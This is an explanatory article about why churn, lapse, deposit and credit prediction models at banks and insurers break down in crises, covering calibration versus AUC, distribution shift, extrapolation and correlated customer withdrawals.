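# How AI systems fail when customers change their behaviour in economic crises and mass withdrawals

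## What customer-behaviour models predict and how they learn

Customer-behaviour models are statistical or machine-learning models that predict what a company's customers will do, such as buy a product, cancel a contract, repay a loan or move their savings. A company builds a model from records of earlier customers' behaviour and applies it to current customers. Retailers, banks, insurers and fund managers rely on these predictions for much of their daily business, and in ordinary years the predictions are usually good enough. In an economic crisis or a mass withdrawal, customers' habits can change within days. The model still reflects the old habits, so it can err in the same direction for many customers at once.

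### Which decisions hang on the forecast

A retailer forecasts demand, meaning how many units of each product each shop will sell over the coming days or weeks, and uses the forecast to decide how much to order. If the forecast is too low, the shelves are empty. If it is too high, the retailer marks goods down or throws them away.

Companies whose customers hold contracts or accounts forecast churn, a customer's departure from a company or product, mostly to decide who should get a retention offer such as a discount. Life insurers forecast lapse, the early end of a policy, which happens when the customer either stops paying premiums or surrenders the policy for its cash value. Much more than a discount is at stake in a lapse forecast, because an insurer pays the costs of selling a policy at the start and earns them back from premiums over years, so it can lose money when a customer leaves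 early. *Applying economic measures to lapse risk management with machine learning approaches* (Loisel, Piette and Tsai, 2019) cites a 2011 European regulatory exercise in which lapse made up about half of all life underwriting risk, the risk an insurer takes on by writing life policies.

Banks have to forecast how long deposits will stay. Customers can empty a current account on any day, so bankers call this money a non-maturity deposit, but most of it stays for years. A bank uses its estimate of how long to decide how much cash to keep and how long-dated the loans and bonds it funds with the deposits can be. Coulier, Pancaro and colleagues, most of them economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), studied these estimates at 67 large euro-area banks. On average, the banks put the maturity at 1.99 years. They treated only a fifth of the money as having no maturity at all, and about a tenth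 as staying for more than seven years. If depositors leave much sooner than a bank forecast, it may have to sell long-dated assets at whatever price it can get.

Lenders forecast repayment. They use the estimate, often a credit score, to decide who gets a loan and on what terms, and to help determine how much money to set aside against losses. Fund managers forecast redemptions, which are investors' withdrawals from a fund, because they must choose how much to keep in cash and easily sold securities. These holdings generally earn less than the rest of the portfolio.

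Some of these decisions depend on which customers will act, and others on how many. A retention team needs to know which customers to call. A bank's treasurer needs to know how much cash to have ready, and it hardly matters which customers withdraw it. The same model is often used for both purposes, and it can work well for one and badly for the other.

### One churn model, from records to a retention offer

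Groll, Wasserfuhr and Zeldin (2022), in *Churn modeling of life insurance policies via statistical and machine learning methods*, describe in unusual detail how a churn model was built at a large German life insurer. The data came from the insurer's data warehouse, which had a row for each part of each contract, with details such as the sum insured, the annual premium and the interest rate written into the contract. A second database recorded trouble in collecting premiums, such as late payments and reminders.

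The team first used these records to make the label, which is the outcome the model has to predict. A contract got a 1 if the customer cancelled it and a 0 if it ended for another reason or did not end. The study period was the calendar year 2018, which served as the training window, the period of past data from which the model learns.

The team then prepared the features, the inputs the model uses to make its prediction. They included the customer's age on 1 January 2018, the length of the contract, occupation, and how often the customer had turned down a scheduled increase in premiums. The team turned the collection records into eight counts, one for each type of payment trouble, covering the previous five years for endowment policies and the previous year for private pensions. Preparing the features involved a good deal of judgement. The list of occupations was too long for the algorithms,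 so the team merged it into coarser groups. For customers who had paid a single premium, the annual premium was blank, and the team filled in a zero.

Next, fitting. The simplest of the five model types that Groll and colleagues tried is the logit, or logistic regression. It multiplies each feature x by a weight β, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum η into a probability π between 0 and 1:

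η = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

π = exp(η) / (1 + exp(η))

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed cancellations most probable. The fitted model gives each contract a probability of cancellation. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of cancellations, and multiplying each probability by the money at stake in that contract before adding gives the expected outflow.

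In an ordinary logit, the intercept β₀ is free to adjust, so the fitted probabilities add up exactly to the number of cancellations in the training data. This guarantees only that the model reproduces the overall cancellation rate of 2018.

A single year of data with one row per contract is also limiting because market interest rates and unemployment are the same in every row. An algorithm therefore cannot learn from these data how cancellations respond when those conditions change. The interest rate written into each contract does vary, but Groll and colleagues point out that it also indicates when the contract was signed, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the contract's age. Loisel and colleagues describe two groups of studies on lapses. One explains the overall lapse rate with factors such as interest rates and unemployment, and the other explains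 individual lapses with the traits of customers and policies. A churn model of the German kind belongs to the second group, although the effects of a crisis fall largely within the scope of the first.

The probability alone does not settle whom to ring. Loisel and colleagues, who worked with more than 600,000 policies from a medium-sized life insurer, start from what a customer is worth:

CLV = Σₜ pₜ Fₜ rₜ / (1 + dₜ)ᵗ

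Here F is the sum insured, p the profit per unit of it, r the probability that the person is still a customer in year t, and d the discount rate. Contacting a customer has a fixed cost, and the incentive is an additional cost. The customer accepts the incentive with some probability, and acceptance raises the values of r. Money spent on an incentive for somebody who would have stayed anyway is wasted. On this measure, boosted trees (described below) did much better than logistic regression. Training the trees to maximise the gain from retention instead of the share of correct predictions raised the gain by a further 26%.

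### Ranking customers and counting them

Discrimination is how well a model ranks customers from less to more likely to act. Calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the customers given a 20% probability of leaving will leave. A model can be much better at one than the other, as the example of an invented bank with 1,000 depositors shows.

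| | Customers | Predicted probability of leaving | Predicted leavers | Leavers in an ordinary quarter | Leavers in a crisis quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 20% | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Group B | 900 | 1% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | | 29 | 29 | 100 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary quarter. In the crisis quarter, everyone in group A leaves and everyone in group B stays. The ranking is still perfect, since every leaver had a higher predicted probability than every stayer, but more than three times as many customers leave as forecast. If each customer has €10,000 in the bank, the treasurer expected to pay out €290,000 and must pay out €1 million.

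The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen leaver had a higher predicted probability of leaving than a randomly chosen stayer, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the AUC rises from about 0.80 in the ordinary quarter to 1 in the crisis, so anyone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

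In a real crisis, some of group B would leave too. But the AUC still wouldn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, because it depends only on their order. Halving every probability leaves it unchanged. Groll and colleagues chose their best models by AUC, which is reasonable for finding which features are associated with cancellation, but it would be a poor way to choose a model for a cash forecast.

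The share of correct predictions does not show how well a model identifies leavers, because leavers are rare in most churn data. In the ordinary quarter, predicting that no customer will leave is correct for 97.1% of customers.

A treasurer would hold some cash beyond the expected total. How much depends on how far the actual total could differ from it, and the simple way to calculate this assumes that customers decide independently of one another. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of about 5 leavers, so 40 leavers in a quarter would be very unusual and 100 practically impossible. The assumption of independence is false in a run, a mass withdrawal in which each customer has more reason to leave because others are leaving.

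### Hand-set assumptions and trained models

The logit belongs to the regression family, whose models add up weighted features. Survival models predict whether and when a customer will leave, and they can use data on customers who have not left yet. A decision tree sorts customers by a series of yes-or-no questions. A boosted-tree model adds together many small trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it, and XGBoost is the best-known program for this. Neural networks pass the features through layers of weighted sums and can have millions of weights. A fixed behavioural assumption needs no fitting algorithm. An expert or a committee writes down that, say, 5% of a certain kind of deposit will leave in a bad month.

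Failures of this last kind of model, which relies on hand-set assumptions, are also relevant to AI. If an expert looks back over ten years of low interest rates and concludes that depositors keep their money in place for two years, a neural network trained on the same period will give a separate figure for each customer but have the same gap in its answer. Depositors in those years had little to gain from moving their money, so the records contain almost nothing on how many would move it for a much better rate, and adding weights to the network does not fill that gap. When a hand-set assumption fails in a crisis, the failure is evidence about the history behind the assumption, so it is relevant to any model that learned from the same history, but it is not evidence about machine learning in general.

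The deposit models that Coulier and colleagues examined lie somewhere between the two. They are statistical models that rest on assumptions about depositors drawn from past data, and banks had calibrated them largely during the long period of low rates. Between mid-2019 and autumn 2023, only about half of the banks reported any change in their modelling assumptions, and the share was not significantly higher after interest rates began rising steeply in 2022. Banks with more uninsured or more digital deposits assumed shorter maturities, as they should. But banks with rate-sensitive deposits did not shorten their assumed maturities when rates went up, and the average across the sample rose from 2 to 2.15 years, because the deposits most likely to leave had already gone and the banks were averaging over the rest. Coulier and colleagues leave open whether the banks underestimated the risk or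 were just slow to adjust their models.

Hand-set and trained models respond differently to a crisis. A hand-set figure is a single visible number that a committee can change in an afternoon, drawing on crises abroad or decades ago that are in no database. Until the committee acts, the number stays the same. A trained model's predictions change whenever its inputs change, which can make them more or less accurate. For example, a wave of late premiums can raise the predicted churn of every customer who pays late, whether or not late payment still predicts churn as it did in the training period.

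Machine learning models mostly don't keep learning once they are in use, so between updates they are about as fixed as the committee's number. European supervisors held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of these banks lets a model go on learning after deployment, so that it stays stable and auditors can check it. But in a survey of 300 banking leaders, covered in IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 36% said that their banks continuously retrain or update their AI models.

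### How widely banks and insurers use machine learning for these tasks

More than 85% of the large banks under ECB supervision use AI in some form, according to a speech by the ECB's Pedro Machado that iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026) summarises. That figure includes legal analysis and IT operations, so it is weak evidence of how many banks use AI to predict customer behaviour.

The best evidence is on predicting loan repayment. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that ten of the 13 participating banks used AI for credit scoring, mainly decision-tree models, and that these ten were about 67% of the large banks with such a system in production. That implies a total of roughly 15 banks, out of the 110 in the supervisors' data for 2024. Many of the participating banks run the new models alongside older ones.

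In the survey reported in IT-Online, a much higher share of banks, 299 of 300, use AI in credit and risk decisions. The survey is more recent than the supervisors' figure, but FT Longitude conducted it with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, and it counts generative AI and AI agents as well as predictive models. The two figures can both be true, but the supervisors' lower one is the better guide to how many banks use a trained model to score their borrowers. That figure could also change depending on the definition of AI, since Singh and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the European Union's AI Act.

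British figures have a similar problem. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises the regulators' survey of October 2026, in which 86% of 196 financial firms reported using AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the mix of respondents had changed. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that generative AI now makes up 56% of the systems that firms reported. Firms normally use another kind of model to forecast churn or deposits. The results also depend on which firms are surveyed. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of financial and real-estate firms had adopted AI.

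EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), from the European Union's insurance regulator, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 companies were using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The survey did not cover the models insurers would use to predict lapses. Work by Groll and colleagues and by Loisel and colleagues shows that such models can be built from insurers' records, but not how many insurers use them.

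Deposit models are the least documented of all. The EBA, the European Union's banking regulator, sent its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) to 85 banks in spring 2026. It listed 19 uses of AI, including credit scoring and customer segmentation but not deposits, liquidity or churn, so a bank that forecasts withdrawals with boosted trees would probably have had to tick "other risk modelling".

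## How a learned relationship breaks

A joint distribution, P(x,y), describes a set of customers by giving the probability of each combination of inputs x (such as age, balance and income) and outcome y (1 for a customer who leaves, 0 for one who stays). Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in the training data and the one for the customers the model is used on. Whether the training data is enough to repair the model depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

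### Three kinds of shift

There are two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x)

P(x,y) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) is the mix of customers, and P(y|x), which a churn model estimates, is the probability that a customer with given inputs will leave. P(y) is the overall frequency of leaving, and P(x|y) is the mix of customers among those who leave or among those who stay.

Covariate shift means that P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. In a recession, more of a lender's borrowers are out of work, but an unemployed borrower may be as likely to miss payments as before. Suppose 20% of unemployed borrowers and 2% of employed ones fall behind. If the unemployed share rises from 2% to 10%, the overall share falling behind rises from about 2.4% to 3.8%. A model that has both rates right will forecast that increase without any changes, as long as the employment records are up to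 date. Covariate shift also happens more slowly in ordinary times. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business whose customers' demographics change over the years.

Label shift means P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose customers download old statements and cancel their standing orders after deciding to leave a bank. In a scare, four times as many may decide to leave, but they show the same signs as leavers did in quiet years.

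Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given a customer's record. A depositor with €300,000 in one account, far more than deposit insurance covers, may be one of the bank's most stable customers in ordinary years but one of the first to withdraw her money when people begin to doubt the bank, even though her record is the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept drift the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relationship it is trying to learn.

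Names for these changes vary between authors. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, call label shift "prior probability shift". Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues (2020), in *DriftSurf*, call covariate shift "virtual" drift and a change in P(y|x) "real" drift. The categories also overlap. Label shift changes P(y|x) too, since a customer with given signs is more likely to be a leaver when leavers are more common, but this change follows a known formula. In one of Qian and colleagues' credit-scoring examples of covariate shift, wages rise across the economy until a model based on income stops working. This looks more like concept drift, because the same income now implies something different about the borrower.

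### Correcting for a new base rate

Take a model trained when 2% of customers left each year, and a customer whom it gives a 10% chance of leaving. The base rate then rises to 8%. If this is a pure label shift, Bayes' rule gives her new probability. The rule is easiest to apply to odds, the probability of leaving divided by the probability of staying:

odds of leaving given x = [P(x|leaver) / P(x|stayer)] × [P(leaver) / P(stayer)]

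Label shift changes only the second bracket, which rises from 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 to 0.08/0.92 = 0.0870, a factor of 4.26. The customer's old odds were 0.10/0.90 = 0.111. Multiplying them by 4.26 gives new odds of 0.473, which is a probability of 0.473/1.473, or about 32%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the same correction for any number of outcomes. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by the ratio of that outcome's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives the same formula but states the assumption as an unchanged P(y|x). This must be a slip, because the algebra holds P(x|y) fixed and an unchanged P(y|x) would leave nothing to correct.

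The correction raises one customer's predicted probability from 1% to about 4% and another's from 50% to 81%, but it does not change how customers are ranked, so anyone monitoring only the AUC would again miss that the forecast was too low. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible model of the old data needs this correction. In the paper's worked example, a correction based on estimated frequencies restored calibration almost as well as one based on the true frequencies.

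Label shift may not apply to customers very often. It fits medicine best, where the disease causes the symptoms. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes a disease that becomes more common but whose signs stay the same, so doctors can keep the test and adjust its probabilities. With customers, causation mostly runs the other way, from circumstances to decisions, so Qian and colleagues expect covariate shift and concept drift in credit scoring.

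A bank can also check for label shift from the inputs alone. Under label shift, leavers look as they always did, so if there are four times as many of them, the customers as a whole must look more like leavers than before. But when a run begins on a Friday, the bank's customers have the same ages, balances and account histories as on Thursday. If P(x) is the same and exits have quadrupled, the link must have changed, at least for inputs that help predict who leaves. The figure of 32% is then only a rough guess, because the extra exits could come almost entirely from one group, such as depositors above the insurance limit. Label shift is more plausible for inputs that follow from the decision to leave, like the cancelled standing orders.

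### Reweighting and the need for overlap

A model that has the right P(y|x) everywhere remains correct under covariate shift. Most models are approximations, though, and they fit best where the training data are densest. A simple model fitted mainly to employed borrowers may be inaccurate for unemployed ones, but the lender loses little money from these errors until many borrowers are unemployed.

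The standard repair, importance weighting, is to refit the model after giving each old customer the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Multiplying P_old(x) by this weight gives P_new(x), so the weighted old data have the same mix as the new population. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that the weighted error on the old data is then an unbiased estimate of the expected error on the new population. But the weighted data still contain the old outcomes, so the method does not correct for concept drift.

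Suppose ten of the 10,000 borrowers in the training data were unemployed, but a tenth of all borrowers are unemployed in the crisis. Each of the ten gets a weight of 100, and everyone else gets about 0.9. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of how much information remains, and here it falls from 10,000 to about 925. Ten people now represent a tenth of the population, so if two of them missed a payment instead of one, the estimated rate of missed payments among unemployed borrowers would double. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that standard importance weighting can be unstable in finite samples and discusses a compromise, raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, each of the ten unemployed borrowers would have a weight of 10, which gives a steadier estimate but corrects less of the difference between the two populations.

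If the old data contain no unemployed borrowers, P_old(x) is zero for them, so the weight is undefined and the lender has no records to weight more heavily. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that where new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones, comparing the old P(y|x) with the new one is arbitrary, because the old P(y|x) could have any value there without contradicting the data.

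One method pairs new inputs with nearby old ones, keeping the total distance between pairs small, and compares outcomes within each pair. It measures concept drift even when the old and new inputs don't overlap, and it gives an upper limit on the model's error in the new population. It can't correct a forecast made at the start of a crisis, because it needs outcomes for the new customers, which are the last data to arrive.

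Lenders create some of these gaps themselves. Qian and colleagues point out that a lender cannot train its next model on applicants it rejected under the previous one. If the lender later loosens its rules, it has no repayment history for the people it now accepts.

A single drop in accuracy can have several of these causes at once. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for separating them. In one example, a model predicted employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Cai and colleagues train another model to tell old records from new ones, and treat the records it cannot confidently place as common to both. Comparing errors on these shared records shows how much of the drop comes from a changed link. The rest comes from a different mix of people, which may include more of a familiar but hard-to-predict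 kind, or some of a kind that was rare or absent in training. Reweighting suits a mix of familiar people, but they say that unfamiliar people or a changed link may require collecting new data.

### Predictions beyond the training range

A model still produces a prediction for a customer unlike any in its training data, and that prediction depends on the type of model. A decision tree splits customers into groups at input thresholds and predicts the average outcome of the training customers in each final group. The outermost group includes every value past the last threshold, so the prediction stays the same however far an input moves beyond it, as it also does in boosted trees.

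Beyond the range of its training data, a linear model continues along the same slope. In a logit model, the slope applies to the logarithm of the odds, so the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1 without reaching either.

How a neural network behaves outside its training data depends on its architecture. The most common type of unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Far from the training data, the output of a plain network of these units follows a straight line in any given direction, and the training data may have done little to constrain the slope. If the units instead have a bounded, S-shaped response, the network's output levels off.

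Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared these types in *TabularMath*, using tables in which a program had computed every answer, such as a final price calculated from a base price, a discount and a tax rate. They trained each model on the rows with the smaller answers and tested it on the 20% with the largest. The table below gives results for 100 tables built from school mathematics problems, each with 102 training rows. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average of the test answers, and a negative value means predictions worse than that.

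| Model | Type | Median R² beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | boosted trees | −4.06 |
| Random Forest | average of many trees | −4.30 |
| Ordinary least squares | linear | −0.76 |
| Quadratic regression | linear, with squares and products of inputs | 0.94 |
| RealMLP | neural network | −4.35 |
| TabM | neural network | −1.18 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | pretrained neural network | 0.76 |

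The neural networks ranged from about as bad as the trees to fairly good. Quadratic regression did best of these seven, presumably because so many of the answers were products of a few numbers, which is the form it assumes. Customer data are a harder case than these tables, which contain no noise. In most of the test rows, the main inputs also stayed within their training range, and only the answers fell outside it.

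A hypothetical life insurer has 100,000 policies, each with a cash value of €50,000 and a guaranteed interest rate. During the training years, market rates were one to three percentage points below the guarantee, so nobody could earn more by surrendering a policy and investing the money elsewhere. About 4% of customers still surrendered each year because they needed cash or could no longer pay the premiums. The insurer trains a boosted-tree model with the gap between the market rate and the guarantee as one of its inputs.

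Market rates then rise to two points above the guarantee. Every policy falls into the tree's outermost group, whose training customers surrendered at 4%, so the forecast is still 100,000 × 4% × €50,000 = €200 million. If 15% of customers now surrender, the insurer has to pay out €750 million. (The 15% is for illustration and is not a measured surrender rate.)

A logit model might have done slightly better. Suppose it had learned that each percentage point on the market rate raises the odds of surrender by a tenth. If the market rate moves from one point below the guarantee to two points above it, the odds are multiplied by 1.1³, or 1.33. The predicted surrender rate then rises from 4% to about 5.3%, and the predicted outflow to about €263 million, which is still €487 million too low. The model misses the rest because customers behave differently once they gain financially by leaving, and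 the training data contain no records from beyond that point.

The logit has the advantage that an analyst can read its slope and judge whether it is believable. *Has COVID-19 killed machine learning?*, a commentary by Blaavand and Wyncoll from the first lockdowns, recommends simple regression models for this reason. Such models' predictions may be just as wrong outside the training range, but an analyst can more easily see why.

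### Why the link itself changes

Concept drift seems to be common in the kind of tabular data that banks and insurers keep. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, examined 172 pairs of training and test populations from eight tabular datasets and found that changes in P(y|x) were the most common kind, although machine-learning research has concentrated on changes in P(x). Zeng, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, found the same in 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets. The two teams share members, so the second finding is not fully independent of the first.

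Zeng and colleagues contrast tabular data with images, where covariate shift dominates, and point to missing variables as a reason for the difference. A photograph usually contains everything needed to recognise what is in it, but a customer's record leaves out much of what makes her stay or leave, so the model has to rely on proxies.

Frequent log-ins, for example, can stand in for worry about the bank. Write z for whether a customer is worried, which no database records. Then

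P(leave|x) = P(leave|x, worried) P(worried|x) + P(leave|x, calm) P(calm|x)

Suppose 40% of worried customers leave and 1% of calm ones do. In a quiet year, 5% of the customers who log in every day are worried, and the rest are checking their spending. The exit rate among these daily users is 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 3%. In a scare, half of them are worried, and the rate rises to 20.5%, although both groups leave at the same rates as before. The bank sees only the log-ins, so for the bank this is concept drift. If it could also observe worry, the change would be covariate shift, and a model with worry among its inputs would cope with it. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on what the company records, and one remedy Cai and colleagues suggest is to look for additional inputs that make the link stable again.

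Sometimes the company knows the cause, but that cause never varied during the training window, like the market rate in the German insurer's single year of records. If the market rate was 1% throughout, a logit with an intercept β₀ and a rate effect β₁ can learn only the sum β₀ + β₁ × 1, which many pairs of values produce. One version of the model, with no rate effect, predicts a surrender rate of 4% at any market rate. Another, with β₁ = 0.5, also predicts 4% at a market rate of 1%, but almost 16% at a market rate of 4%. Both fit the training data equally well, so no test on those data can show which is right. A tree cannot split on an input that has only one value, so its predictions stay the same at any market rate, as in the version with no rate effect.

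The link can also change when a company or government changes its policy. The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. People take the current policy into account when they decide what to do, so their behaviour changes when the policy does. If customers follow a decision rule y = d(x, g), where g is the policy, then data collected under policy g₀ show how they behave under that policy, d(x, g₀), but not how they would behave under a new policy g₁, which is d(x, g₁).

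When a government guarantees all deposits during a run, it changes g for every depositor, and a balance above the old insurance limit may no longer predict a withdrawal. Qian and colleagues note that a borrower's risk can change after the lender changes the loan's interest rate. Using a churn model can also make it less accurate. If a company gives discounts to customers who look likely to leave, some customers who work this out will start to look likely to leave.

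*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large US online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. The training data covered people who first bought between January and September 2012, with 368 inputs from their first 30 days. The retailer had never offered more than 20% off until October 2012, when it launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion. The outcome takes a year to observe, so the model built in September 2013 was trained only on customers who had joined before the promotion began. The retailer then used it on people who joined from October 2013 onwards. The AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for XGBoost. Customers who had received large discounts by email were more likely to leave in the old data but less likely to leave in the new data.

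Switching between these two algorithms would have made almost no difference. It is less clear that the link reversed. Getting three items for the price of one is a discount of about 67%, far outside the old range, and a plot of the two groups' inputs shows little overlap. If the promotion counts towards the discount variable, the new data may mostly describe offers that no earlier customer had received, and the effect of a 15% discount could be unchanged. The Lucas critique predicts that behaviour will respond to the new policy, but not in which direction or by how much.

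Economists often respond to the critique by modelling the reasons for a decision. For the invented insurer, that would mean a rule such as "a customer surrenders when the gain from moving the money exceeds the surrender charge plus the trouble of moving it". The insurer could still use this rule once market rates exceed the guarantee, when the 4% average is no longer reliable. But it would have to put a money value on the trouble of moving, which it can't estimate from the training years.

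### Whether more data or a larger model would help

The insurer has 100,000 policies, which seems like plenty. How much they reveal depends on how many different economic conditions they cover. Suppose that in each period all customers share a common shock, with a standard deviation of τ across periods, and that individual differences come on top of it with variance σ². If a company observes m customers in each of T independent periods, the variance of its estimate of the long-run exit rate is

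τ²/T + σ²/(mT)

Suppose the long-run rate is 4%, so σ² is about 0.04 × 0.96, and τ is two percentage points. One period with 100,000 customers then gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. Increasing that to a million customers still gives 2.0, because the extra customers shrink only the second term, which was already tiny. Spreading the original 100,000 records over ten periods reduces the error to about 0.6 percentage points.

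A company that ignores the common shock will calculate an error of 0.06 points from its 100,000 records and believe that it knows the exit rate almost exactly. But those records are close to a single observation of how the economy affects customers. The company cannot estimate τ from them, because that takes at least two periods. Data from ten consecutive years of low interest rates would not be much better, because the formula assumes that the periods are independent.

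More data help when they add variation in the factors that influence withdrawals. A company could use records from another country or an earlier decade, or compare regions where unemployment rose by different amounts. Policies with different guaranteed rates provide some variation within a single year, though the effect of the rate is hard to separate from that of the contract's age, as in the German data.

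The *TabularMath* experiments tested the effect of adding more rows of the same kind. When Cheng and colleagues gave TabPFN v2.5 sixteen times as many rows, its share of exactly correct answers rose by 22.5 percentage points within the training range but by 0.4 points beyond it, which is indistinguishable from zero. Exact correctness is a strict standard for anyone who only needs a forecast of the right size, and the results on R² are more mixed. TabM, which had done worse than guessing the average, reached a median R² of 0.455 beyond the range with the largest tables, so more rows can evidently help some networks follow a trend further.

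However, the rows already contained that trend. To show this, Cheng and colleagues ran a program that searches for formulas on the same small tables, and it answered 76% of the out-of-range questions exactly. They conclude that the tabular models had all the information they needed and failed because of their built-in assumptions. The insurer is worse off because the jump in surrenders above the guarantee appears nowhere in its data, so even a perfect search for formulas would not find it.

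There is little evidence on larger and pretrained models. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested TabPFN version 2 on nine datasets with distribution shift. The model was less accurate than XGBoost under both covariate shift and concept drift, though the gap was smaller under covariate shift. In the *TabularMath* tests, version 2.5 extrapolated much better than version 2, which had a median R² of −1.34. However, those tests keep the underlying rule fixed, so they contain no concept drift. Wang and colleagues compared 45 methods and found that training methods designed to guard against the worst case in a range of possible shifts did no better than ordinary training.

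A model's size may matter more once records of the new behaviour start to arrive. Tahmasbi and colleagues found real drifts in which a model with many parameters could fit both the old and the new data, so continuing to update it was more efficient than starting again.

A large language model, by contrast, can draw on knowledge from outside the table. Given the small tables and their column names in its prompt, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, answered 39% of the out-of-range questions exactly, against 9% for TabPFN v2.5 on the same tables. But its performance was erratic. It solved about a third of the tables completely and got no out-of-range answer right in most of the others. A model trained on accounts of past bank runs might likewise predict that depositors would respond to a rate they have never been offered, but arithmetic puzzles are weak evidence that it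 would predict the size of the response correctly.

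## Why customers leave at the same time, with fund redemptions as the example

A model can give every customer the right probability of leaving and still be badly wrong about how many leave in a particular quarter. The gap between the actual total and the sum of those probabilities depends on how closely customers' decisions are linked, which the individual probabilities don't show.

### How a small correlation changes the total

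Suppose a company has n customers, each leaves with probability p, and the decisions of any two customers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the share who leave is

p(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

The variance of the average across n customers is the sum of their n individual variances and the covariances of all n(n−1) ordered pairs, divided by n². When a company has many customers, the pairs vastly outnumber the customers, so even weak correlations between customers can account for nearly all of the variance.

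If n = 100,000, p = 5% and customers decide independently, the standard deviation of the share who leave is about 0.07 percentage points, so the share will nearly always be between 4.8% and 5.2%. If ρ is 0.05, the standard deviation is about 4.9 points. A correlation of that size is easy to miss. When one customer leaves, the probability that any other given customer leaves rises from 5% to 9.75%. Yet the 100,000 customers then provide no more diversification than 20 independent ones would. Signing up more customers barely reduces the variance, which approaches p(1−p)ρ instead of zero. The common shock in the previous section, which moved the exit rate by two percentage points around 4%, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.01.

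Studies of individual customers usually assume that customers act independently. Kiermayer (2021), in *Modeling surrender risk in life insurance*, compared logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost and neural networks on simulated policies, and gave a formula for the confidence interval around the predicted surrender rate. The formula assumes that policyholders act independently given the model's inputs. For 100,000 policies with a predicted surrender rate of 5%, it gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.14 percentage points. If policyholders' decisions had a correlation of 0.05, the same calculation would give plus or minus 9.6 percentage points. The lower end of that interval is below zero, which is impossible for a surrender rate, so the normal distribution behind the formula no longer fits.

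The standard deviation alone doesn't show the shape of the distribution. A figure of 4.9 points could come from an exit rate that constantly drifts up and down, or from one that is 4.3% in 98 quarters out of 100 and 39% in the other two. In the second case, ten years of independent quarters would have a 45% chance of containing no bad quarter. If none occurred, the company would conclude from its records that exits hardly vary.

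### Copycats and contagion among policyholders

Life insurers have traditionally predicted surrenders with an S-shaped curve. Its input is the gap between what a customer could earn elsewhere and what her policy pays. The curve starts at a low plateau, which insurers estimate from data, and ends at a high one, which an expert sets because nobody has observed it. Loisel and Milhaud (2011), in *From deterministic to stochastic surrender risk models*, objected that a single curve gives only an average, and that customers' decisions become more correlated just as the gap widens. They called this a correlation crisis, and modelled it as

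Iₖ = Jₖ I₀ + (1 − Jₖ) Iₖ*

Iₖ is 1 if policyholder k surrenders and 0 if she stays. Jₖ is 1 if she is a copycat, who follows the common decision I₀, and 0 if she makes her own decision, Iₖ*. She is a copycat with probability p₀, and I₀ and Iₖ* each equal 1 with probability p. Both p and p₀ rise with the gap.

Suppose that in a crisis p is 30% and half of the policyholders are copycats. If the common decision is to stay, only 30% of the independent half surrender, which is 15% of all policyholders. If the common decision is to leave, the copycats add 50 points and the total is 65%. The average is still 30%, as the S-curve would predict, but the actual rate is either 15% or 65%.

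If people become copycats independently of one another, the correlation between two policyholders is p₀², or 0.25 here, because both have to be copycats. Loisel and Milhaud give it as p₀, which would be right if either everyone in the portfolio copied or no one did.

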